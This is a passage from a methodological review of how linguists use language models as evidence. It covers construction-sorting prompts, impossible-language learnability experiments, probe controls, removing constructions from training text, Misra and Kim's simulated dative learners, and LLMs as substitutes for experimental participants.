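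That conclusion depends on how consistent random sorting would be, which Dunn and Eida don't report. They used 100 prompts, each with six sentences drawn from a set of 100, so about 86% of the pairs that appear together do so only once and can't be sorted inconsistently. If those pairs count as 100% consistent, picking three sentences at random from each prompt would score about 94% to 97%, at least as high as nearly all of GPT-4's results. If only pairs that appeared together more than once count, random picking would score about 76%, and GPT-4 really was consistent. Dunn and Eida don't specify which pairs they counted.

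Similar scores under all five names don't show that GPT-4 picked the same sentences under each name. Better evidence comes from the clusters that Dunn and Eida formed from sentences GPT-4 had picked together. They report that 71% to 80% of sentences occurred only with others from their own cluster. Taken literally, this would be strong evidence of stable sorting, because GPT-4 must have picked each sentence about 15 times. But if the figure counts pairs of sentences, chance could explain much of it. With 85 sentences in one cluster and 15 in the other, 74% of random pairs would fall within a single cluster.

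Even if the sorting was stable, GPT-4 may have sorted by something other than grammar. Dunn and Eida showed that both clusters of passives contained sentences with *driven by* and *arrested*, so GPT-4 didn't sort by verb alone, but a few matched examples can't rule out sorting by topic or style. The prompt also asked for three instances, which implied that there were three. GPT-4 answered only a handful of times that none matched, and a person given the same instructions would probably have picked three as well. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this kind of prompt gives a false hypothesis almost no chance to fail, but weak evidence that GPT-4 has constructions that people lack.

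### Clusters in the hidden states

In their other experiment, Dunn and Eida averaged the hidden states of Pythia-1.4B into one list of numbers per sentence. Using these lists, a simple classifier told the real clause types apart with F-scores of 0.88 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. A clustering program then split the 100 sentences of each type into two groups by the similarity of their lists, and a classifier learned to predict a sentence's group. It scored 0.94 to 0.99, higher than for the real clause types. The passives formed a single group, so the classifier had nothing to predict for them.

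To reduce the effect of vocabulary, Dunn and Eida subtracted from each list the list for the same words in random order. The invented groups still scored 0.93 to 0.99, but the real types' scores fell to between 0.79 and 0.87. When they compared sentences from the two groups, they found no grammatical difference.

The high scores were almost inevitable because the clustering program drew the boundary using the same hidden states that the classifier used to recover it. If someone splits 100 people into a taller half and a shorter half, a classifier trained to predict each person's half from their height will be nearly perfect, even though the halves aren't two distinct kinds of people. In an ordinary study, the linguist labels the sentences before looking at the hidden states, so a false analysis succeeds only if the labels happen to match some difference that the model represents. That could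 easily happen, since a linguist's examples of a supposed construction may share a topic or a style. The experiment doesn't show how often it does.

Dunn and Eida's general argument doesn't depend on either experiment. They imagine an English speaker who knows 10,000 constructions and a model that has learned 9,000 of them, plus 20,000 that no speaker has. The model would score 90% on a test of known constructions, even though only 31% of its constructions were real. Minimal pairs can't reveal the extra ones, because a linguist has to know about a construction to write pairs for it.

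### Languages that no community speaks

Learnability claims raise a similar problem, because a model might learn patterns found in no human language as easily as patterns that human languages have. For example, no known language puts an agreement marker a fixed number of words after the verb. Generative linguists explain such gaps by innate limits on what children can learn, and they call languages outside those limits impossible. In the *New York Times* in 2023, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility".

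If a model can learn reversed English as well as English, its success with English does little to explain why languages are as they are, because that success doesn't depend on any property that English has and reversed English lacks. Futrell and Mahowald, who reject this argument, compare it to the complaint about epicycles, the circles upon circles that Ptolemy used to describe the paths of the planets. The complaint is that enough epicycles can reproduce any path, so their fit to the real ones explains nothing. But a model that learns both languages could still be a counterexample to the claim that a particular rule can't be learned without innate grammar.

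Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested Chomsky's claim by training small GPT-2 models from scratch, each on a different systematically altered version of English text. Some versions put the tokens of every sentence in random order, or in a scrambled order that was the same for all sentences of a given length. Others shuffled tokens within small windows, or reversed all or part of each sentence. The subtlest versions removed the verb's ending and marked singular or plural with a symbol four tokens or four words later. In the control for these, the symbol came directly after the verb.

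Kallini and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Every altered version was harder to predict than its control. Random order was hardest, followed by the fixed scrambles and the shuffles within windows, while reversal and the displaced symbols made little difference. The models learned where the displaced symbols belonged, but predicted them less strongly than the control model did. Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2, like people, is biased towards information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to be close together.

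McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, tested GPT-2's bias toward nearby information by training it on simple artificial languages. In each language, a fixed number of the previous symbols, from one to eight, carried no information about the next one. GPT-2 came within 1% of the best possible score on every language, but the bias made it learn more slowly the further back the useful information was.

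### The typological experiment

Ziv and colleagues extended the method beyond English. If ease of learning helps explain which patterns languages have, a model should learn real languages more easily than altered ones. They trained a small transformer on Wikipedia text in up to four languages and on altered versions of the same text.

| Change to the text | Languages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing everything after a random point | English, Italian, Russian | Altered version harder in all three |
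| Reversing the whole sentence | English, Italian, Russian, Hebrew | Altered version easier in Italian |
| Swapping the first and third tokens | English, Italian, Russian, Hebrew | Altered version easier in all four |
| Putting a marker three tokens after each verb instead of directly after it | English, Italian, Russian | Altered version harder in all three |

Some altered languages were also easier than a different real language. Reversed Italian, Russian and Hebrew all had lower perplexity than ordinary English.

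A larger study, *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025), tested GPT-2 on real text in nine languages and on six altered versions of each. The real text was easier in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. It was easier in eight of the nine languages when the change swapped neighbouring tokens, but in only two when the change reversed the whole sentence. A bias towards locality could explain part of this, because reversing a sentence leaves every pair of words as far apart as before. GPT-2 seems to have preferences, but they don't match the distinction between possible and impossible languages.

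Comparisons between different languages are less reliable. In the larger study, Italian and Russian were harder than every version of the other languages, including English, reversing the smaller study's ranking. Results also depend on the measure. *Anything Goes?* (2025) reports that GPT-2 largely separated real languages from impossible ones. Its perplexity didn't distinguish word orders that occur in noun phrases from those that don't, but a test of how it generalized did.

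Ziv and colleagues also caution that learning, communication and historical accident all shape languages. A small difference in ease of learning could grow over many generations. A theory with weak grammatical biases could therefore be true even if perplexity is equal, and a small advantage for real languages isn't enough to establish it.

### Whether a model has to fail

Two commentaries on Futrell and Mahowald's article interpret these results in opposite ways. In one, *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) argue that the languages models struggle with are either random or more complex. Random order contains no word-order rule to learn, and a different fixed scramble for each sentence length amounts to learning many languages at once. They add that any learner must do badly on some kinds of data, so it is no surprise that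 models have difficulty with a few languages. In their view, success with even some impossible languages shows that models don't learn as people do. They also cite Ziv and colleagues as showing that models learn partly reversed languages "just fine", but the January 2026 version of that study found these languages harder for models to learn.

Futrell and Mahowald reply that every altered language in the 2024 study was harder than English, and that a model doesn't have to fail on impossible languages to be informative. They point to a 2003 study by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real language. But *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) cites the same study as evidence that the brain distinguishes possible from impossible languages. People may learn an artificial counting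 rule as a puzzle, using different abilities from those children use to acquire language. Kallini and colleagues found no such division in their GPT-2 models, which tracked agreement in much the same way whether the symbol came directly after the verb or four words later.

Both sides describe the data fairly, since the differences exist but many are small. Current models cannot explain why languages lack counting rules, because the differences are too small and depend too much on the set-up. Futrell and Mahowald's reply still justifies studying models' biases.

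Even these biases may weaken as models get larger. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, found that moving the verb's marker four words along raised perplexity by 33% for GPT-2 but by only 1% for Qwen2.5-14B. The larger models had learned ordinary English before Jia and colleagues trained them on the altered text, so the result is weak evidence about a child's starting point. The perplexities also look suspiciously low. Even a model given a sentence's ten different tokens couldn't get below about 4.5 on a random ordering of them, yet Qwen2.5-14B averaged 3.4 on randomly ordered sentences. The averages may include many very short sentences or easily predicted filler, which would make all the gaps look smaller.

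Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, propose a way to use the mixed results. Researchers would train models on matched possible and impossible languages, state how a property of the model corresponds to one of people, and then change the model's design to separate the languages better, for example by limiting its nearly perfect memory for earlier words. Experiments on people can't replace this work, because raising children on an impossible language would be unethical. But if researchers keep adjusting a design until it separates the languages on their list, its success is no longer evidence. They need to test the finished design on languages they set aside beforehand.

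### Giving a hypothesis a chance to fail

Before asking a model about a disputed construction, a linguist can run the same test on several invented constructions, and on established ones under unfamiliar names. The prompt should let the model pick any number of sentences, including none. The linguist should repeat the test on the same sentences with different names and examples, and calculate the score that random sorting would get. If the invented constructions score as well as the disputed one, the model's results are not evidence for the disputed one.

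The usual control for probes is to scramble the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorizing words. They trained probes on the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. The simplest probe was 97.2% accurate on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one extra layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success on the real task shows much less about what ELMo had learned. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the scrambled labels never vary, whereas a word like *love* can be a noun or a verb, but it agrees that probes need controls.

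To check a probe that seems to detect a construction, a linguist can assign verbs at random to two imaginary constructions, so that, for example, every sentence with *buy* belongs to one and every sentence with *change* to the other. If the probe learns this division as well as it learns the proposed construction, it may only be recognizing verbs.

A learnability claim needs unattested patterns as controls. The linguist can train the same model design on a version of the language that differs only in the rule being tested, using several sets of random starting weights and more than one language. Keeping everything else the same is hard. Hunter (2025), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, points out that the rules in that study differed in distance as well as in kind, since they placed symbols either right after the verb or four words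 later. The models may have had trouble with the distance rather than the counting.

Hunter's remedy is to test two rival rules that both move the symbol away from the verb. One puts it four words away, and the other puts it after the verb's object, however long the object is. In these examples, S is the symbol for a singular subject.

| Counting rule | Structural rule |
|---|---|
| She paint the old garden fence S | She paint the old garden fence S |
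| She paint the fence before lunch S | She paint the fence S before lunch |
| She paint it in a bright S green colour | She paint it S in a bright green colour |

The two rules agree on the first sentence and disagree on the others. Hunter proposed this comparison but did not run it. Running it would require deciding some questions of grammar, such as what counts as the object in "look up the number". If models learned the structural rule more easily, that would be much better evidence that they share the human preference for structural rules over counting rules. If they learned both equally well, the earlier difference probably came from distance.

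## Choosing the model and reproducing known results first

A linguist would have to train new models to run Hunter's comparison of a counting rule with a structural rule, because no existing model has been trained on English with an S after every verb's object. Most linguists instead start from a model that someone else trained for another purpose, and must decide whether it is suitable for testing their claim. Before relying on it, they can check whether it reproduces known results from experiments on people.

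### Matching the model to the claim

Almost any extra text in the right language and dialect helps a model that stands in for speakers. But a model used to support a claim about learnability needs training text that resembles what a child hears, in both content and amount. Other text can get in unnoticed, for example through the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Misra and Kim (2024), in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, trained their models only on speech to children and borrowed their tokenizer's design from BabyBERTa. BabyBERTa's makers had built its tokenizer partly from other text, so Misra and Kim rebuilt it from their own training text.

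Instruction tuning may make a model a better stand-in for a human speaker. In a learnability study, though, a base model is safer, because the linguist can't tell whether a tuned model learned a rule from ordinary text or from the tuning.

Linguists also need to be able to reuse the same model. Ambridge and Blything lost access to theirs when OpenAI withdrew it. A company can also update a model without changing its name, and the model may then no longer agree with speakers as closely as it did when a linguist tested it. A model with open weights can be saved, and other researchers can repeat the experiment or examine the model's internal workings. Misra and Kim published all their trained models.

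Futrell and Mahowald agree with critics that too much research relies on closed, very large models trained mostly on English. They see this as a limit of current research, not of language models, and call for reproducible studies that vary the amount and diversity of the training text. Some researchers already do this by training small models themselves, which also lets them choose what to leave out of the training text.

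### Removing a construction from the training text

A model that accepts "a terrible five weeks" may have memorized similar phrases or learned the pattern from other parts of English. To find out which, a researcher can delete every instance of the pattern from the training text, train a new model on what remains and test it on the pattern.

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, called this method controlled rearing, after experiments in which biologists raise animals without some ordinary experience. Their models, trained on modest amounts of text, learned the construction even when the text contained no genuine instances of it. They could do so because the text contained related constructions, such as "a few days", which also puts *a* before a plural noun.

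Removing examples of a construction from a model's training text helps test learnability claims, because arguments from the poverty of the stimulus assume that children lack certain evidence. Lan and colleagues instead added parasitic gaps to a model's training text, and its performance improved. Researchers can use both methods to find out how much direct evidence a given kind of learner needs.

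In *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, Yao, Misra and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the dative alternation, the choice between "The guide gave a map to the visitor" and "The guide gave the visitor a map". The second version is called the double-object pattern. English speakers tend to put the shorter phrase first, and so do language models. The models may have learned this preference from the datives in their training data, or from a general tendency in English to put short phrases before long ones.

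Yao and colleagues found that a model's preferences between dative forms depend on both the datives it reads and the rest of its training text. Altering the datives neutralized the usual preferences, but models that had read no datives still preferred to put the shorter phrase first. A linguist who finds this preference in a model therefore can't conclude that the model learned it from datives.

Removing a construction from the training text depends on finding every instance. Misra and Kim's program, which used automatic grammatical analysis and a list of verbs, found 5,261 double-object datives and 2,724 with *to* in their training text. If such a program missed just 3% of the datives, about 250 would remain in the supposedly dative-free text. Deleting sentences also removes their other words, so the researcher should train a comparison model on text with the same number of randomly chosen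 sentences removed. This retraining is practical only with small models, which tend to learn less grammar.

### A procedure for simulated learners

Misra and Kim's paper opens with a story that the cognitive scientist Jeff Elman told in 2010. In the early 1980s, David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a simulation of how people recognize letters. When they ran it to see what else it would do, it produced effects that nobody had expected. They then tested people, who behaved just as the simulation had.

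Misra and Kim want to make such discoveries less dependent on luck. They compare language models to laboratory animals, which scientists study when experiments on people are too difficult. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a problem that is hard to study in people.
2. Check that the model meets some basic preconditions.
3. Check that it reproduces the results of earlier experiments on people.
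4. Simulate experiments that nobody has run.
5. Turn the results into hypotheses and test them on people.

They chose to study how children learn the dative alternation. A child who hears "She delivered the box to them" may correctly infer that "She delivered them the box" is also possible. But the same inference from "They said hello to me" leads to "They said me hello", which English speakers reject. Nobody tells the child which verbs allow both patterns, and a verb the child has heard in only one pattern may still allow both. Researchers have found many possible cues, but few experiments have tested which ones children use, partly because it is hard to recruit enough young children.

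Misra and Kim trained five transformers, each with 8.4 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The five differed only in the random starting values of their parameters. The training data was 4.21 million words of speech to American children up to the age of six. By Misra and Kim's generous estimate of a million words a month, a child hears that much in just over four months. Each model was trained on the full data ten times.

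### The three preconditions

The first precondition is that the model knows basic English grammar. Misra and Kim tested this with Zorro, a set of minimal pairs covering 24 phenomena. Zorro uses only words that occur in the models' training text, so a wrong answer can't be due to unfamiliar vocabulary. Their models, which varied in network size and training settings, scored between 73.3% and 79.4%.

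The second precondition is specific to datives. In the training text, 26 verbs occurred in only one of the two dative patterns. According to published classifications, 12 of these verbs, such as *deliver* and *kick*, allow both patterns in English, and 14, such as *say* and *explain*, tend not to. Misra and Kim wrote 70 sentence pairs for each verb and measured how much less probable the unseen pattern was than the seen one. If a model has learned from cues in context, this drop in probability should be smaller for *deliver* than for *say*.

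The models showed this difference. It was 0.291 on Misra and Kim's scale for verbs heard only with *to* and 0.079 for verbs heard only in the double-object pattern, and both were significant (p < .001). The evidence is weaker than those p-values suggest, because the test allowed for differences between the five models but not between verbs. The double-object result compares six verbs with only two, *cost* and *wish*. Misra and Kim had also chosen the final network design partly because it showed the largest difference.

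Frequency is another possible explanation. In the training text, *say* appears with *to* 78 times, *carry* 31 times, *explain* 20 times and *introduce* 14 times, whereas the six alternating verbs that appear only with *to* occur between one and seven times each. A model could avoid "They said me hello" just because *say* appears with *to* so often. The other eight non-alternating verbs that appear with *to* are about as rare as those six, so comparing these two groups would show whether context matters too.

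The third precondition is that the model treats a new word as a verb. Misra and Kim added the invented verb *pilked* to the model's vocabulary, represented by a random list of numbers. They then trained the model on a single sentence containing the word, such as "Jenny pilked it to a boy with blue pants", preceded by a sentence introducing Jenny. Only the numbers for *pilked* could change, so everything else the model had learned stayed the same.

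Misra and Kim tested the result by putting *pilked* into 200 sentences with a gap for a verb, such as "You ___ the boat", and 200 with a gap for a noun or an adjective, such as "That's a ___ of the zoo". The models gave the verb sentences the higher probability about 96% of the time. They also used this test to choose when to stop training and keep the numbers for *pilked*. A child gets no such help, but the high score does show that the models had learned what kind of word it was.

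### Three findings from experiments with children

Misra and Kim then tried to reproduce three findings about how children learn invented verbs. In 2007, Conwell and Demuth reported that children as young as three who had heard a new verb in the double-object pattern also used it with *to*, but those who had heard it with *to* rarely used it in the double-object pattern. In 2017, Arunachalam reported that children understood a new verb in the double-object pattern better after hearing it with *to* than after hearing it in the double-object pattern itself. Arunachalam's results, combined with those of Rowland and Noble from 2010, suggested that children learned equally well from double-object sentences whether the thing given was animate, like a frog, or inanimate, like a ball.

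Misra and Kim measured the models' average log probability per token on real sentences from speech to children, with *pilked* in place of the verb. A difference of 0.31 means each token was about 1.4 times as probable on average.

| Comparison | Same result as children? | Difference | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from one pattern, tested on the other | Yes, better from double-object to *to* | 0.31 | 6.11 | < .01 |
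| Learning from *to* or from double-object, tested on double-object | Yes, better after *to* | 0.77 | 7.39 | < .01 |
| Animate or inanimate thing given, learned and tested in double-object | Yes, no significant difference | 0.09 | 0.59 | .59 |

The second result is the most impressive. The models did worse on the pattern they had just seen, although a program trained to predict text might be expected to do best on it. The test sentences were also the same in both conditions. However, the caption of the chart for this result gives the opposite result, more learning after double-object sentences, which would mean the models failed to reproduce Arunachalam's finding. The caption is probably a mistake, because Misra and Kim's text, their discussion and an earlier version of the analysis with fewer sentences all report the advantage after *to*.

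The first result is harder to interpret because the two conditions used different test sentences, 95 with *to* and 160 in the double-object pattern. If the sentences with *to* were easier to predict, perhaps because *to* is often predictable, the models could have shown the same asymmetry without learning anything about *pilked*. A better measure would be how much more probable each set became than when the models learned the verb from a neutral sentence such as "She pilked".

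The third result is a null result, and with only five models, the lack of a significant effect is weak evidence that there is none. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from about −0.4 to 0.6, so it includes effects as large as the asymmetry that Misra and Kim counted as a success. The evidence about children is also indirect, because Arunachalam used only inanimate things and Rowland and Noble used animate ones, so no single experiment compared the two. To show that a model reproduces a null result, the researcher should decide beforehand how small a difference counts as none, then test whether the model's difference is smaller.

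### From 128 scoring schemes to two hypotheses

After reproducing the three findings, Misra and Kim varied the sentence from which the models learned *pilked*. They changed whether the thing given and the recipient were pronouns, animate, definite (*the ball*, not *a ball*) and already mentioned, and how much longer one phrase was than the other. Dropping the impossible combinations left 756 for each pattern. With several sentences for each combination, they had 36,288 items, far more than anyone could test on children.

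English speakers tend to put phrases that are pronouns, definite, short or already mentioned before phrases that are not, a tendency linguists call harmonic alignment. Misra and Kim turned it into a score based on eight features, four of the thing given and four of the recipient. A sentence gets one point for each feature that fits the expected order, plus or minus an amount for the difference in length between the two phrases. For animacy, the sentence gets a point for an animate recipient and a point for an inanimate thing, whichever comes first. "Laura pilked her a box with blocks", following a sentence that mentions *her*, scores 10.1. "Mark pilked a cup with water her" scores −2.1, because the recipient is a cup, the thing given is a person, and the longer phrase comes first.

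They compared this scheme with rivals that favor other combinations, such as animate things being given. The harmonic scheme best predicted how readily the models extended *pilked* to the other pattern, whichever pattern they had learned it from. Testing rival schemes helps guard against the kind of false confirmation that Dunn and Eida warned about, because a rival could have predicted the results better than the preferred hypothesis.

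Each of the eight features can count either way, which gives 256 schemes. Misra and Kim tested 128 because they held that a scheme and its exact opposite must fit equally well. But the score also includes a length component, which stays the same when the features are reversed, so opposite schemes can fit differently. By this reasoning, half the distinct schemes went untested. The harmonic scheme would probably still fit best, since all its components had positive effects when Misra and Kim analysed them separately.

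That analysis also showed that the phrase right after the verb mattered more than three times as much as the second phrase. Misra and Kim hypothesized from these results that children extend a new verb to the other pattern more readily if the sentence they heard it in had its phrases in the expected order, and that the features of the first phrase after the verb matter more than those of the second.

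Misra and Kim explain the first hypothesis by statistical preemption, the idea that learners treat an unexpected choice of words as a sign that the expected one is not allowed. A child who hears "Jenny pilked a box with blocks to me" might have expected "Jenny pilked me a box with blocks". The speaker would probably have said that if *pilk* allowed it, so the child may infer that it doesn't.

The experiments Misra and Kim propose with children need only eight conditions. Some compare sentences in which both phrases fit the expected order with sentences in which neither does. The others use sentences in which only one phrase fits, to test whether the first phrase matters more. Children could choose which of two scenes matches a sentence, or rate sentences by pointing at cartoon faces. In the November 2026 version, two years after the paper first appeared, Misra and Kim still describe the hypotheses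 as untested.

### How much a reproduced result proves

Misra and Kim required the models to match only the direction of the children's effects. A model that had nothing in common with children but always showed some clear difference would match two directions by chance about one time in four. Matching the null result adds little further evidence. Reproducing three findings is much better than reproducing none, but a poor simulated learner could reproduce all three.

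Misra and Kim's procedure doesn't set a minimum score for the model. They chose the best of the designs they had tried, and it scored 0.4 points below the top score on Zorro. A model that gets about one pair in five wrong may be good enough for simple sentences about boxes and balls, but someone else could use the same procedure to justify a model that scored 60%. A linguist can avoid this by writing down the required scores before training any models.

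Models that reproduce known results may also fail to predict new ones. Two of the reproduced findings concern which pattern the child heard, whereas the new hypotheses concern features of the phrases in that pattern. The only reproduced finding about such a feature is that animacy made no difference. The models could therefore match all the earlier results from children and still respond to definiteness or length in a way that children don't. It would have been more convincing to reproduce an experiment in which such a feature changed what children did.

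The second hypothesis may come from the learning procedure. During training on the new sentence, the models' numbers for *pilked* were adjusted to predict the words around it, and the nearest phrase is the first one after the verb. Its greater influence could be an effect of this method, unrelated to how children learn verbs. Misra and Kim could test this by changing how the models learn the new word and checking whether the phrases still differ in influence. That would cost much less than an experiment with children.

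### Rerunning linguistic experiments on a chatbot's model

Researchers who want a model to replace participants often test it by rerunning a published experiment on the model. *Are Large Language Models the Future Crowd Workers of Linguistics?* (Ferrazzo, 2025) did this for two experiments with GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. In the first, by Cruz, 34 Spanish-English bilinguals completed sentences such as "Está feliz __ boy con su pelota" ("The boy is happy with his ball") with *el* or *la*, the masculine and feminine words for *the*. English nouns have no gender, so Cruz asked how often speakers use the gender of the noun's Spanish translation.

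Ferrazzo told the model that it was a Spanish-English bilingual and ran each sentence separately as many times as there had been participants. Ferrazzo ran the whole procedure twice and averaged the results. The table shows how often the model's choice matched the gender of the Spanish translation. Some translations, such as *frontera* ("border"), have an ending that shows their gender, and others, such as *miel* ("honey"), don't.

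| Type of noun | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Things, masculine in Spanish | 89% | 96% |
| Things, feminine in Spanish | 62% | 80% |
| Feminine things whose ending shows gender | 55% | 88% |
| Feminine things whose ending doesn't show gender | 70% | 73% |

Both people and the model matched the Spanish gender more often for masculine nouns, and Ferrazzo concludes that the model aligns well with people. But the last two rows show that the ending had opposite effects on people and the model. When the Spanish word had a feminine ending, people chose *la* less often (55% against 70%) and the model chose it more often (88% against 73%). A linguist with only the model's answers would have been wrong about the effect of the ending, one of the factors the experiment was designed to test.

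Ferrazzo also describes the model as outperforming people because it matched the Spanish gender more often. But the experiment measured what bilinguals say and had no right answers, so a model that matches the gender more often than they do is a worse substitute for them.

The second experiment, by Lombard and colleagues, asked French speakers whether a sentence contained a new word, or an old word with a new meaning. The model matched people less well with the basic prompt, and better after Ferrazzo asked it to reason step by step. This is a reasonable way to find a good prompt, but people's answers can't independently test a prompt they helped to choose. Ferrazzo's procedure even allows researchers to try different wordings on one simulated participant "until the expected model's output is matched". Researchers should choose the wording on one set of sentences and measure agreement on another.

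### Main effects and interactions

In a larger comparison from psychology, by Cui and colleagues, GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects published in dozens of experiments, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions (cited in Hoq and Weninger, 2026, *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*). A main effect is the average difference that one factor makes, such as how much a credibility label changes people's ratings of a headline's accuracy. An interaction is a difference in the size of that effect between groups or conditions, such as a label that sways conservatives more than liberals. GPT-4 also tended to produce larger effects than people did, and it produced significant effects where the original studies had found none.

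Hoq and Weninger tested three models on the headline example. In their experiment, 522 people had rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, some with an AI-generated credibility label and some without. For each rating, the researchers gave a model the headline, any label and a description of the person, and asked it for a rating. They ran the same statistical analysis on the people's ratings and the models' ratings. The table gives partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by other factors.

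| Effect | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 2 (9B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.168 |
| Interaction of label and political affiliation | 0.002 | close to 0 | 0.008 | 0.011 |

All three models would pass a test that checked only the direction of the label's effect, even though Llama's effect was more than fifty times too large. GPT-5.2 came closest to people on the main effect but showed almost no interaction, which was small in people too. Gemma's interaction was four times too large. This is only one experiment with three models, and Gemma and Llama are small, but even the strongest model reproduced the average effect better than its variation between groups.

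Syntactic arguments depend heavily on interactions between factors. For example, a linguist might claim that clauses with *whether* are islands. "What do you wonder whether John bought?" sounds bad, but either the long distance between the question word and its gap or the *whether* clause itself might lower its rating. The linguist therefore compares four sentences, and claims an island only if the long distance lowers the rating more in a *whether* clause than elsewhere. The ratings here are invented, on a scale from 1 to 7.

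| Sentence | Speakers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Who thinks that John bought a car? | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| What do you think that John bought? | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Who wonders whether John bought a car? | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| What do you wonder whether John bought? | 3.0 | 3.5 |

For the speakers, the long distance lowers the rating by 1 point in a *that* clause and by 3 points in a *whether* clause. The extra 2 points are the island effect. For the model, it lowers the rating by 2 points in both, so there is no island effect. Yet the main effects are the same in both columns, where the long distance lowers the rating by 2 points on average and *whether* lowers it by 1.5. The model also rates the last sentence worst, as speakers do, so it would pass a minimal pair that compared that sentence with any of the others. A linguist who checked only main effects or minimal pairs would therefore miss that the model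 lacks the island effect.

The success rates from psychology may not apply to syntax. Island effects are often large, while many interactions in psychology are small, and some of the published ones may have been chance results that no model could reproduce. A linguist can check how well a model predicts island effects by testing it on islands already established in experiments with speakers, and on similar clauses that experiments have shown not to be islands. If the model gets the size of those interactions roughly right, its prediction about a disputed clause deserves some trust, more than good results on agreement or word order would justify.

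To compare interactions, the linguist also needs to measure people and models on the same scale. Ratings bunch up near the top of a seven-point scale because speakers can't give a perfect sentence an 8, while log probabilities have no such limit. An interaction can appear or disappear when one scale is stretched relative to the other, even if both rank the sentences the same way. The simplest solution is to ask the model for ratings on the speakers' scale. If the linguist has to use log probabilities, they can use ratings of other sentences to work out how the two scales correspond.

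Large models may also reproduce a published result by recalling the paper. Misra and Kim's models couldn't do this because they were trained only on speech to children. A linguist who wants to use a large commercial model as a stand-in should therefore test it partly on results that aren't yet public, for example by collecting a small set of new judgements and running the model on them before publishing.
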